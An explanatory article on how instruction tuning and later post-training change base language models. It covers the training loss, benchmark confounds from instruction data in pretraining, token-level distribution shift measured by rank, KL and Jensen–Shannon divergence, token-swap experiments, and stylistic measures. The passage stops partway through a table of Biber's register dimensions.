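# How instruction tuning changes base language models, and how the change is measured

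## From base model to instruction-tuned model

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A *base model* is one that has completed only its main training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus of web pages, books, papers and computer code. Instruction tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on examples of requests with good responses, which turns the base model into one that answers requests. Almost every chat assistant has gone through it, usually followed by other kinds of training. Researchers broadly agree on the method but disagree about whether the tuned model can do something new or only does more readily what the base model could already do.

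### Why a base model may not answer

For a text made of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the model computes

$$p_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and pretraining adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the corpus. To generate text, a program picks a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

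Nothing in this procedure marks a request as something to fulfil. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". On the web, that sentence might open a forum post or appear in a list of things to ask a cook. In a list, the most likely next line is another request, such as "Give me a recipe for cake", so a base model that writes it has predicted well. Customers of OpenAI's GPT-3 encountered this behaviour early on. Fortune (2022) reported that the system, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well begin writing similar requests.

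A base model can also give a wrong answer for reasons that have little to do with its ability to answer correctly. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the mistakes. They found such passages in the pretraining corpus of an open model, OLMo 2, including one on a common error in applying supply and demand. A base model that continues "Question: … Answer:" with an error may be reproducing that pattern. They conclude that we cannot treat a base model's output as an honest attempt at the question. That is probably too strong as a general rule, because a prompt that opens with several correctly solved problems makes another correct solution the likely continuation. But when the prompt is a request with no such examples, a base model's low score combines cases where it can't answer with cases where it could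 but doesn't.

### The training step

Each example in the tuning data pairs an instruction with a response that fulfils it. Before training, a program puts each pair into a fixed layout called the *chat template*. The template that Hewitt and colleagues use contains, in order, a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an end-of-sequence token. Hewitt and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they replaced the words for user and assistant with arbitrary letters, so the wording of the markers seems to matter little. It matters more that the text after the second marker is always a successful response in the tuning data.

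Write $u_i$ for the $i$-th instruction and $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,n_i}$ for the tokens of its response. With $k$ pairs, training then looks for the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid u_i, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1}).$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens of one response. Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The loss is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.9$, or about 2.41, and two thirds of it comes from the middle token. If training raises that token's probability to 0.8, the loss falls to about 1.02. The model's predictions also depend on the instruction tokens, but these add nothing to the sum, so training does not push the model to predict them. Leaving them out, called masking, is more a convention than a necessity. Hewitt and colleagues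 cite work by Shi and others in which including the instruction tokens in the loss gave better results.

Instruction tuning teaches the model when to stop. Web pages rarely end where an answer would; a recipe, for example, is followed by comments and links. In the tuning data, every response ends with an end-of-sequence token, so the model learns to make that token probable once the answer is complete, and the program generating the text stops when the token appears.

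Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token. Chan and colleagues list three differences from pretraining: the data are pairs of instructions and responses, a template surrounds each pair, and the loss is computed only on the response.

OpenAI hired contractors to write the example responses for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. Developers now rely heavily on other language models to write them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, whose Instruct version learned from about 2.15 million prompts. The team replaced responses from older OpenAI models with responses from GPT-4.1. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of public data, human-written prompts and synthetic instructions from stronger "teacher" models. A model tuned on a teacher's responses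 picks up the teacher's habits, and the teacher has usually been through preference tuning, a later stage of training. A model that has had only supervised tuning can therefore show some effects of preference tuning, which makes it harder to tell what supervised tuning does by itself.

The method is only a few years old. FLAN and T0, both published at a 2022 conference, recast many existing language-processing datasets, such as translation and question answering, into a common format of instructions and answers. InstructGPT, published the same year, used requests that customers had typed. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers built datasets around what users might want. In 2023, Stanford's Alpaca showed that 52,000 instruction-answer pairs were enough to make Meta's Llama follow instructions better than people expected at the time.

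### What comes after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is normally the first stage of *post-training*, which covers all training after pretraining. *Preference tuning* usually follows. Its data consist of prompts, each with two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate model to predict these judgments and use its scores as rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate model and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and the worse response. In many recent models, the last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers problems such as mathematics and programming tasks, an automatic check scores the answers, and training reinforces those that pass. This order is customary but not required, and DeepSeek,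 a Chinese developer, has applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

### What a comparison can attribute to instruction tuning

Research on instruction tuning often uses three measures. A *win rate* is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers one model's response to another's, so 50% means a tie. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and answers are scored by the final number. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format.

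Many studies compare the base model and the chat model that a company has released under the same name. This comparison is easy to make but hard to interpret, because the difference between the two models combines the effects of everything the company did after pretraining and so reveals little about any one stage. *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026) gives the GSM8K score of Google's Gemma3-4B as 0.38 for the base version and 0.76 for the chat version. It lists reinforcement learning and added mathematics and code data as likely reasons, neither of which is part of instruction tuning as such. The chat model scores lower in other pairs. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), which allowed 20 attempts at each GSM8K problem, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 95.4% as a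 base model and 91.5% as a chat model. The two studies differ in model size and in the number of attempts, so they do not contradict each other.

When a developer publishes a checkpoint after every stage, researchers can measure each stage's effect separately. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, including two further tests, MATH (competition mathematics) and PopQA (factual questions). The win rate is measured against a fixed reference model and corrected for length, because judges tend to favour longer responses.

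| Test | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning (DPO) | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Win rate (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

The later stages added almost nothing on IFEval. Scores on that test have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points across repeated runs, so the small changes in the first row may be noise. The later stages added 19 points on MATH, and they raised the win rate by 27 points and then lowered it by 10. Comparing only the base model with the final release would not have separated the effects of these stages.

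Each training stage changes both the data and the method, so a gain between checkpoints could come from either. The first column also reflects more than one round of instruction tuning on a base model, because the team began the Instruct version from a checkpoint that had already had supervised training on long worked reasoning. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from that checkpoint raised the average score across ten benchmarks by 3.3 points.

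The cleanest way to measure the effect of instruction tuning is to tune a base model and change one thing at a time. Hewitt and colleagues did this with two base models of 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024. They tuned every weight on LIMA, a set of 1,030 chosen pairs, repeated the training five times and had a language model judge the results. The base Llama won 2.4% of the time against its instruction-tuned version, and the base OLMo won 4.7%. The researchers used no preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so the gap comes from those 1,030 pairs together with the template. The effect of a thousand pairs on a small model from 2023 or 2024 may not carry over to two million pairs on a large recent one, and commercial developers seldom publish such experiments on the models people use.

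### Base models that have already seen instructions

All of these comparisons assume that the base model is a fair baseline, which is doubtful for recent models. Many developers now add a stage called *mid-training* between pretraining and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage keeps the next-token objective but uses richer data, often with instruction data mixed in. It cites experiments in which a mix with about 1% instruction data noticeably reduced the amount of instruction tuning needed later.

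Olmo 3's base model was trained on instruction data during mid-training, and its developers published the mixture. Of the 100 billion mid-training tokens, 1.1% came from the instruction-tuning set of an earlier model, Tülu 3, and 5.0% from FLAN. About another 8% were reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions written mostly by other models. The team also trained on an intermediate version of the mixture with and without the instruction data and traces, keeping the number of tokens constant. Including them raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Because the team removed the instruction data and traces together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

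The Olmo 3 team kept the chat template out of the mid-training data. In a trial that included the template's special tokens, the base model output those tokens in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answer. With the same template written in ordinary characters, the score was 46.02. The team finally chose to join each instruction and response with blank lines. When instruction tuning begins, Olmo 3 has therefore already been trained on requests followed by helpful replies, but not on the chat template's markers.

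Olmo 3 is unusual mainly in its openness. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes giving extra weight to instruction-formatted data during base pretraining. According to *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's announcement of a 400-billion-parameter model, most models released as "base" have some instruction data in their training. Arcee had an interest in making this claim because it was also releasing "TrueBase", a checkpoint from the same run trained without such data, but other developers' documents support it. *Trinity-Large-Base*, the model card for Arcee's ordinary base version, places that checkpoint before any instruction tuning, yet lists only TrueBase as free of instruction data. "Base" here refers to the stage of training and does not guarantee that the corpus excluded instruction data.

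Instruction data can also enter a base model's training data by accident, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot output. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, and does not rule out that Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' text.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures how much "training on the test task" affects benchmark scores. The term covers including instruction data in pretraining, using question-and-answer templates, and choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmarks, but not leaking the test questions. The study split 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into older and newer groups at November 2023, about when developers' reports began to mention such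 practices. At equal estimated training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

Then they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, because the older models gained far more from the fine-tuning. Scores still rose steadily with computation, so a ceiling does not explain the convergence. The researchers could also reproduce the original gap by fine-tuning only the older models, which then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than their untouched versions.

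On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, older and newer models did equally well when the researchers scored each possible answer by its probability as a continuation. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the models to choose one, the newer models led by 12 points. Since the questions were the same, the newer models' advantage came from handling the multiple-choice format better, and probably not from knowing more science or having memorised the test.

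A weakness of the study is that it uses release date as a proxy for exposure to test-like material, because most developers do not disclose their pretraining data, and instruction data are only one part of that exposure. Still, the direction of the bias is fairly clear: if a base model has already practised answering, instruction tuning has less to add and its measured effect is smaller. A researcher who tunes an older model such as Pythia, which scored no better than chance on these tests before fine-tuning, will find a dramatic change. A researcher who starts from Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining mixture included instruction data, will find a modest one and may conclude that ordinary text had taught the model nearly everything. Researchers who do the tuning themselves still face this problem, because they do not control the pretraining. The remedy is to choose a base model whose training history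 is known. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B-Feb2024 because its makers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining, while for Llama-2-7B they had no such assurance. The two models gave similar results, which makes those results harder to attribute to hidden instruction data.

### Two readings of the change

Suppose a base model with a clean history answers the tiramisu prompt with another request, and its tuned version answers with a recipe. One view is that tuning only made a recipe more probable than a list of requests. The corpus was full of recipes, and the base model could already write one. The superficial alignment hypothesis, a strong form of this view, holds that tuning teaches little beyond the format to use with users. Another view is that at least some tuning builds a new capability, such as a problem-solving procedure that the base model could not carry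 out under any prompt.

Instruction tuning probably elicits an ability to write recipes that the base model already had. This is less clear for mathematics, where data and training aimed at the subject can change scores substantially. Asking whether the base model *could* have produced a given answer does not settle the question, because the model gives every string of tokens a probability above zero. The difference between eliciting an ability and creating one is well defined only if we limit how many samples, or how much search, the base model may use.

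## Comparing next-token predictions position by position

Both the base model and its tuned version output a *next-token distribution*, the probability of every token that could come next, given the text so far. Researchers can give the two models the same text and measure the difference between their predictions, called the *token distribution shift*. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known measurements in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They found that the two models usually give the highest probability to the same token, and took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The counts are fairly solid, but it is much less clear that tuning has changed a model only slightly when few tokens differ.

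### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

The tuned model first writes a complete response to a question $q$ by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The tokens of this response are $o_1, \dots, o_n$. For each position $t$, the researchers then give the base model the question and the tokens $o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}$, and rank the whole vocabulary from most to least probable according to the base model. The rank of $o_t$ in this list is its *base rank*. Lin and colleagues call a position *unshifted* if the base rank is 1, *marginal* if it is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if it is above 3.

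Suppose the question is how to make tiramisu, and the tuned model's response begins "To make tiramisu". With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the predictions for the first position might look like this:

| Token | Tuned probability | Base probability | Base rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| To | 0.80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| The | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 |
| ## | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| I | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 |

The tuned model picks "To", which has base rank 4, so the position counts as shifted. The base model's most likely token was "##", which starts a heading in Markdown. The program adds "To" to the text instead of "##", then computes the base model's prediction for the second position.

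In an appendix to the 2024 conference version, Lin and colleagues explain that they gave each tuned model the question in its official chat template, but gave it to the base model in a plain layout that labels one block as the query and the next as the answer. This difference in layout may account for some of the measured shift. The plain layout also strongly suggests that an answer should follow, which probably makes the shift at the start of the answer smaller than it would be after a bare question.

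### Measuring the size of a difference

A rank gives the order of the tokens but not how far apart their probabilities are. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P$ for the tuned model's distribution and $Q$ for the base model's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is the average, over tokens drawn from the tuned model, of the logarithm of how much more probable the tuned model makes them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the tiramisu example, the four tokens contribute $2.22 - 0.11 - 0.12 - 0.05$, or about 1.94 nats. The large term belongs to "To", which the tuned model makes 16 times as probable.

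KL divergence depends on direction. Measured from base to tuned, the same example gives 1.51 nats. It also has no upper limit, and becomes infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to a token that $P$ allows. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

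The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and lies between 0 and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In the example, $M$ gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.425, 0.2, 0.275 and 0.1. The two KL terms are about 0.32 and 0.37, so the divergence is about 0.35, about half its maximum.

A position can count as unshifted by rank and still have a large divergence. Suppose the tuned model gives "To" a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three tokens 0.01, while the base model gives "To" 0.28 and the others 0.24 each. "To" has base rank 1, so the position counts as unshifted. Yet the KL divergence is 1.11 nats and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.30, almost as high as in the shifted example. Under greedy decoding, both models would pick "To" here, but with random sampling the base model would pick another token 72% of the time.

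The KL divergence also depends on which tokens are included. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compared Llama 3 8B with versions of it tuned on different datasets. It computed the KL divergence only at the first predicted token, used only the tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. Limiting the calculation to ten tokens stops thousands of improbable ones from distorting the result, but it can also exclude a token that is probable under the base model but not under the tuned one. In the tiramisu example, keeping only the tuned model's top two tokens would drop "##" and lower the KL divergence from 1.94 to 1.40.

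### What the rankings showed

In 2023, Lin and colleagues applied the method to three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the share of positions in each category.

| Base model | Tuned model | Tuning | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | Supervised, then human feedback | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Supervised only | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
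| Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-instruct | Supervised only | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

For Llama-2-7b-chat, the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. For the two models with supervised tuning only, the figure was about 95%. (The paper's text gives the share of shifted positions, where the token falls outside the top three, as 5% to 7%, but the 92.2% figure implies 7.8%.) Vicuna, one of these two, has the same base model as Llama-2-7b-chat, but preference tuning may not explain the three-point gap between them, because their developers also used different supervised data and each count covers a different set of responses. Preference tuning may also have influenced Vicuna indirectly, since it was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, which had been through preference tuning.

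Factual words mostly fell at unshifted positions. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, Llama-2-7b-chat generated "Chihuahua", and the base model ranked the same name first at that position. The base model's top predictions also matched most of the details about the dog's weight and length. For facts like these, the method gives good evidence that the knowledge came from pretraining.

In the conference version, Lin and colleagues list tokens that often shifted in each pair. These include "Thank", "Hello", "However", "cannot", "sorry" and "Rem" (the first piece of "Remember"). The end-of-sequence token comes first in all three lists, as expected if tuning teaches a model when to stop. The researchers describe the shifted tokens as mainly stylistic: greetings, transitions and safety warnings.

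A list of frequent tokens is weak evidence for that description, because words that fit any response are more likely to make the list. "However" can appear in an answer about anything, while "Chihuahua" appears in very few. Content words could therefore make up a fair part of the shifted positions even if no single one is frequent enough to be listed. Some of the listed words also affect more than tone, since a response that starts with "I cannot" usually refuses the request. Refusals were probably common in this test, because 200 of the 1,000 prompts came from collections of malicious requests and attempts to provoke harmful output.

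The shift was largest at the start of a response and shrank as the response went on. The average KL divergence fell with position, and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose close to 1 towards the end. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's token had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions.

*Nudging* (2024) later repeated the comparison on three other models, Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, and found that the base and tuned versions disagreed more often where the base model was more uncertain. This makes sense because only a large change can displace a token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.99, while a slight change can reverse the order of two tokens at 0.30 and 0.28. The paper used this pattern to steer a base model by inserting tokens from the tuned model where the two would probably disagree.

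The decline with position does not hold for every kind of tuning. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) confirmed it for a base model and a released instruct model from Alibaba's Qwen family, but not for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, which writes a long worked solution before it answers. DeepSeek made it by supervised tuning alone, on text from its larger model R1. The share of positions where its top token differed from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base and instruct models dropped to about 20% early in the response, then rose and stayed near 30%. The differences clustered at the beginnings of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

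Model size is probably not the main reason for the disagreement in that comparison. The models differ about twentyfold in size, which could cause disagreement by itself, but a small reasoning model trained on similar data stayed close to the large one throughout. If size is not the main reason, supervised tuning can produce a shift that persists through a long response, provided the training responses are unusual enough.

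The experiment also gives a rough idea of how often any two competent language models would agree. A small chat model and a much larger reasoning model chose the same token at about 70% of positions. This makes the 77.7% agreement between Llama-2-7b-chat and its base model less striking, although the two comparisons used different kinds of text. Much of any text leaves little choice about the next token. For example, after "Rem" at the start of a sentence, almost any model will predict the rest of "Remember".

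### Supervised tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Sparse shifts have also been found after RLVR, a form of post-training that reinforces answers that pass an automatic check. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way. The trained versions answered each problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 32 times, and the researchers computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model at every position. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the version trained with SimpleRL, a method that holds the model closer to its starting point.

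These figures cover only the most probable tokens, which together make up 70% of the probability, because the program sampled only from those. This cut-off can make the divergence exactly 0 even when the models differ. For example, if one model gives a token a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.72, only that token is kept for both models. The pattern also held when the team used estimates of the full distributions, so the cut-off does not explain it.

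The results also confirm that base rank misses some large changes. At positions where the divergence was above 0.1, about 30% of the RLVR models' top tokens already had base rank 1, so Lin and colleagues' categories would count those positions as unshifted. A word's identity also doesn't determine whether it will shift. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the divergence was low at most of its occurrences.

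For comparison, Meng and colleagues tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. This supervised tuning changed predictions at many more positions than DAPO did, and by larger amounts. Divergence was highest near the start, as under RLVR, but stayed elevated across the whole response. At the positions that changed most, the supervised model also more often chose tokens outside the base model's top three, including some the base model had given very little probability.

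Other comparisons also find that supervised tuning changes a model's predictions more than reinforcement learning does. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems, once by supervised tuning on a larger Qwen model's correct solutions and once by reinforcement learning guided only by the final answers. Supervised tuning produced higher KL divergence and more changes in token rank, both on reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning. *SRFT* (2025) reports the same contrast on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where changes in token probability clustered near zero under reinforcement learning and were much larger under supervised tuning.

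The likely reason is that the two methods train on text from different sources. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so training can only reinforce tokens that the model at least sometimes picks. In supervised tuning, the answers come from elsewhere, and the model may have given some of their tokens a very low probability $p$. The loss, $-\log p$, is highest for those tokens, so training strongly raises their probability.

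A broad shift in predictions can have side effects. Huan and colleagues used supervised tuning to train a model on solutions that included long chains of reasoning. Its score rose from 60.4% to 85.0% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, but fell from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 87.8% on MATH500 and 70.0% on IFEval.

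All these experiments used mathematics or reasoning data, and ordinary instruction tuning may behave differently. Vicuna and Mistral-7b-instruct had only supervised tuning, and only about 5% of their tokens shifted by rank. How much supervised tuning changes the predictions seems to depend largely on how different the training responses are from what the base model would have written. For example, much more web text resembles a polite recipe than resembles pages of self-correcting reasoning.

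### From a few tokens to a whole answer

Tuning can greatly change how likely a model is to produce a given answer, even if only one token in twenty shifts. For example, if 12 tokens (6%) in a 200-token answer are shifted and the base model gives each of them a probability of 0.01, their joint probability is $0.01^{12} = 10^{-24}$. The probability of the whole answer can't be higher than that, because none of the other 188 tokens has a probability above 1. If the tuned model gives each of the same 12 tokens a probability of 0.8, their joint probability under that model is about 0.07.

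The value of 0.01 is an assumption, but the ranks alone limit how probable the answer can be. A token in fourth place or lower cannot have a probability above 0.25, so 12 of them have a joint probability of at most $0.25^{12}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. An answer like this would also contain about 26 marginal tokens, each with a probability of at most 0.5, which lowers the limit to below $10^{-15}$. Someone sampling from the base model would almost certainly never see this answer.

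The base model may still be able to answer the question. Any particular text of 200 tokens may be very improbable, and the base model might give the same recipe under a heading, in different words. The calculation shows only that the probabilities of whole answers can change enormously even when the share of shifted tokens is small.

The KL divergence makes the relation between tokens and answers exact. Write $P$ and $Q$ now for the two models' distributions over complete answers, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ for their predictions at position $t$. As Meng and colleagues set out in a lemma,

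$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, q_t(\cdot \mid x_{<t})) \big],$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, sampled from the tuned model. The differences at single positions simply add up. If 12 positions average 1.94 nats each, as in the tiramisu example, and the other 188 average 0.01, the total is about 25 nats. A typical answer from the tuned model is then tens of billions of times as probable under that model as under the base model. If the 188 quiet positions averaged 0.1 nats instead, they would add nearly 19 nats, almost as much as the 12 conspicuous ones. Small changes at unshifted positions therefore count too.

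Counting changed tokens also treats a change from "Yes" to "No" the same as one from "Hello" to "Hi", even though more of the response depends on the first. Lin and colleagues asked Mistral-7b-instruct whether Facebook had changed its name. The model answered "No" and then stated that the company was still called Facebook, Inc. The base model, given a prompt with some sample answers, replied "Yes" and explained the change to Meta. This is a single case, but it shows how an early word can constrain the rest of a response.

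### Swapping tokens between models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed tokens matter by replacing some of one model's tokens with the other's. In the forward version, the base model writes the solution. At each position, the program computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.1 in the runs on Qwen2.5-32B, the RLVR model supplies the next token. After a fixed number of these interventions, the base model finishes alone. In the reverse version, the RLVR model writes the solution and the base model supplies the tokens where the divergence exceeds the threshold.

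The table shows about how many interventions it took to reach the other model's accuracy on AIME 2024, counting only those that changed the token.

| Main writer | Source of inserted tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Above 44% |
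| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

Swapping in 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own 12.7%. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token accounted for the gain, though the first few made a measurable difference.

The researchers changed the tokens and then observed the accuracy, so this is evidence about cause, unlike a count of shifted tokens. The forward result is more informative because it means the base model can carry out most of a solution if something else makes a few dozen or a few hundred of the choices. The reverse result is easier to obtain, since one mistake can ruin a long calculation. Still, the inserted base tokens were mostly plausible, and a human reader might have accepted them.

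The researchers conclude that RLVR steers the model towards lines of reasoning that the base model could already follow. Their data support this to some extent. At high-divergence positions, the RLVR model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

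But in these experiments the trained model evaluates every position, its predictions help determine where to intervene, and it supplies the token used there. If a grandmaster chose 8% of a club player's moves, at the critical moments, the club player would win many more games, but this wouldn't show that the player already knew those moves. The swaps show that the improvement comes from a small set of choices, but not whether the base model could make those choices reliably by itself within any realistic number of attempts.

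The team ran these swaps only with RLVR models. Supervised tuning on reasoning data shifts predictions at many more positions, so reproducing or undoing its effects would probably take more swaps.

### The effect of reading the tuned model's text

In all the rank comparisons, the base model is given a response that the tuned model has written, so the comparison measures how well the base model predicts the continuation of a good answer that is already under way. In the tiramisu example, the base model's top prediction for the first token was "##". This counts as one shifted token, the program puts "To" in its place, and at the next position the base model very likely also predicts "make". The comparison leaves out what the base model would have written after "##", even though starting with that token would have changed the rest of its response.

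This also affects how to interpret the decline in shift at later positions. By the fiftieth token, the base model's context contains the opening of a polite, well-organised answer, so the likeliest continuation is more text in the same style. Base models are good at picking up patterns from the preceding text, which is called in-context learning. The decline shows that a base model can continue in an assistant's style once the tuned model has established it, and this led Lin and colleagues to try replacing tuning with a prompt. But the decline does not show that tuning left the later predictions unchanged, because the comparison never tests what the base model would predict at those positions after an opening of its own.

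Response length also affects the overall share of shifted tokens. Suppose that 40% of the first ten tokens shift and 4% of all later ones do. Then about 11% of the tokens shift in a 50-token answer and 5% in a 400-token answer, although tuning has had the same effect at each position. A low overall share may therefore partly reflect long answers, so comparisons between models are safer when they match responses by length or report the share at each position.

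On reasoning problems, the tuned model's text can supply the reasoning that the base model is being tested for. Once a solution has set up the right equation and worked through it, a base model may rank the correct result first because the preceding lines leave few other plausible continuations. Agreement on that token does not show whether the base model would have found the equation. The argument from the Chihuahua example is stronger, because the preceding words did not contain the answer. The forward swaps have less of this problem than the rank counts, because the base model writes most of the solution in them.

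The most direct check is to let the base model write its own responses. Lin and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7b, using the same plain layout as in their token comparison, and had OpenAI's models grade the results from 1 to 5. The base model scored 3.05 for helpfulness and 1.57 for safety, while Vicuna scored 4.43 and 4.60, although only 4.8% of positions counted as shifted between the two models.

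## Changes in the style of responses

Lin and colleagues described the tokens that shift under tuning as mainly stylistic. Other researchers measure style across whole responses. They generate complete texts with base and tuned models, count features in those texts, and compare the counts with counts from human writing. Most of these comparisons find that tuned models write less like people than base models do. The size of the difference is less certain, because it depends on the prompts and the choice of human texts.

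### How researchers count style

Style here means the features of a response that could change while its content stayed the same.

| Aspect | What a program counts |
|---|---|
| Length | Words or tokens per response, words per sentence |
| Layout | Headers, bullet points, numbered lists and bold text |
| Discourse markers | Phrases that organise a text, such as "in conclusion" |
| Grammar | Constructions such as passives, which a program finds by labelling each word's grammatical role |
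| Register | Many grammatical counts combined, to place a text near conversation, news, fiction and so on |

For features other than length, researchers usually convert counts to rates, such as occurrences per 1,000 words. Many then divide the model's rate by the human rate. If a model writes 6 headers per 1,000 words and people write 2, the ratio is 3. This ratio is unstable for rare features, because a few more or fewer occurrences in the human text can change it severalfold.

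Register is the hardest aspect to count, since no single feature defines it. The linguist Douglas Biber published the standard method, *multidimensional analysis*, in 1988. Biber counted 67 features in texts of many genres and used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find features whose rates rise and fall together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in fiction and both rare in legal contracts. Biber called each such group a dimension and interpreted this one as narrative. A text's score on a dimension is

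$$D = \sum_{j \in P} \frac{f_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} - \sum_{j \in N} \frac{f_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $f_j$ is the rate of feature $j$ in the text, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its mean and standard deviation in the reference texts. $P$ contains the features that rise together, and $N$ those that fall as the others rise. Suppose a story has 80 past-tense verbs per 1,000 words, against a reference mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. They add 2 to its narrative score. Dividing by the standard deviation stops very common features from swamping rare ones.

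Biber's six dimensions each run between two opposites:

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in conversation | Informational, dense with nouns |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Dependent on the situation ("here", "yesterday") | Explicit in its references |
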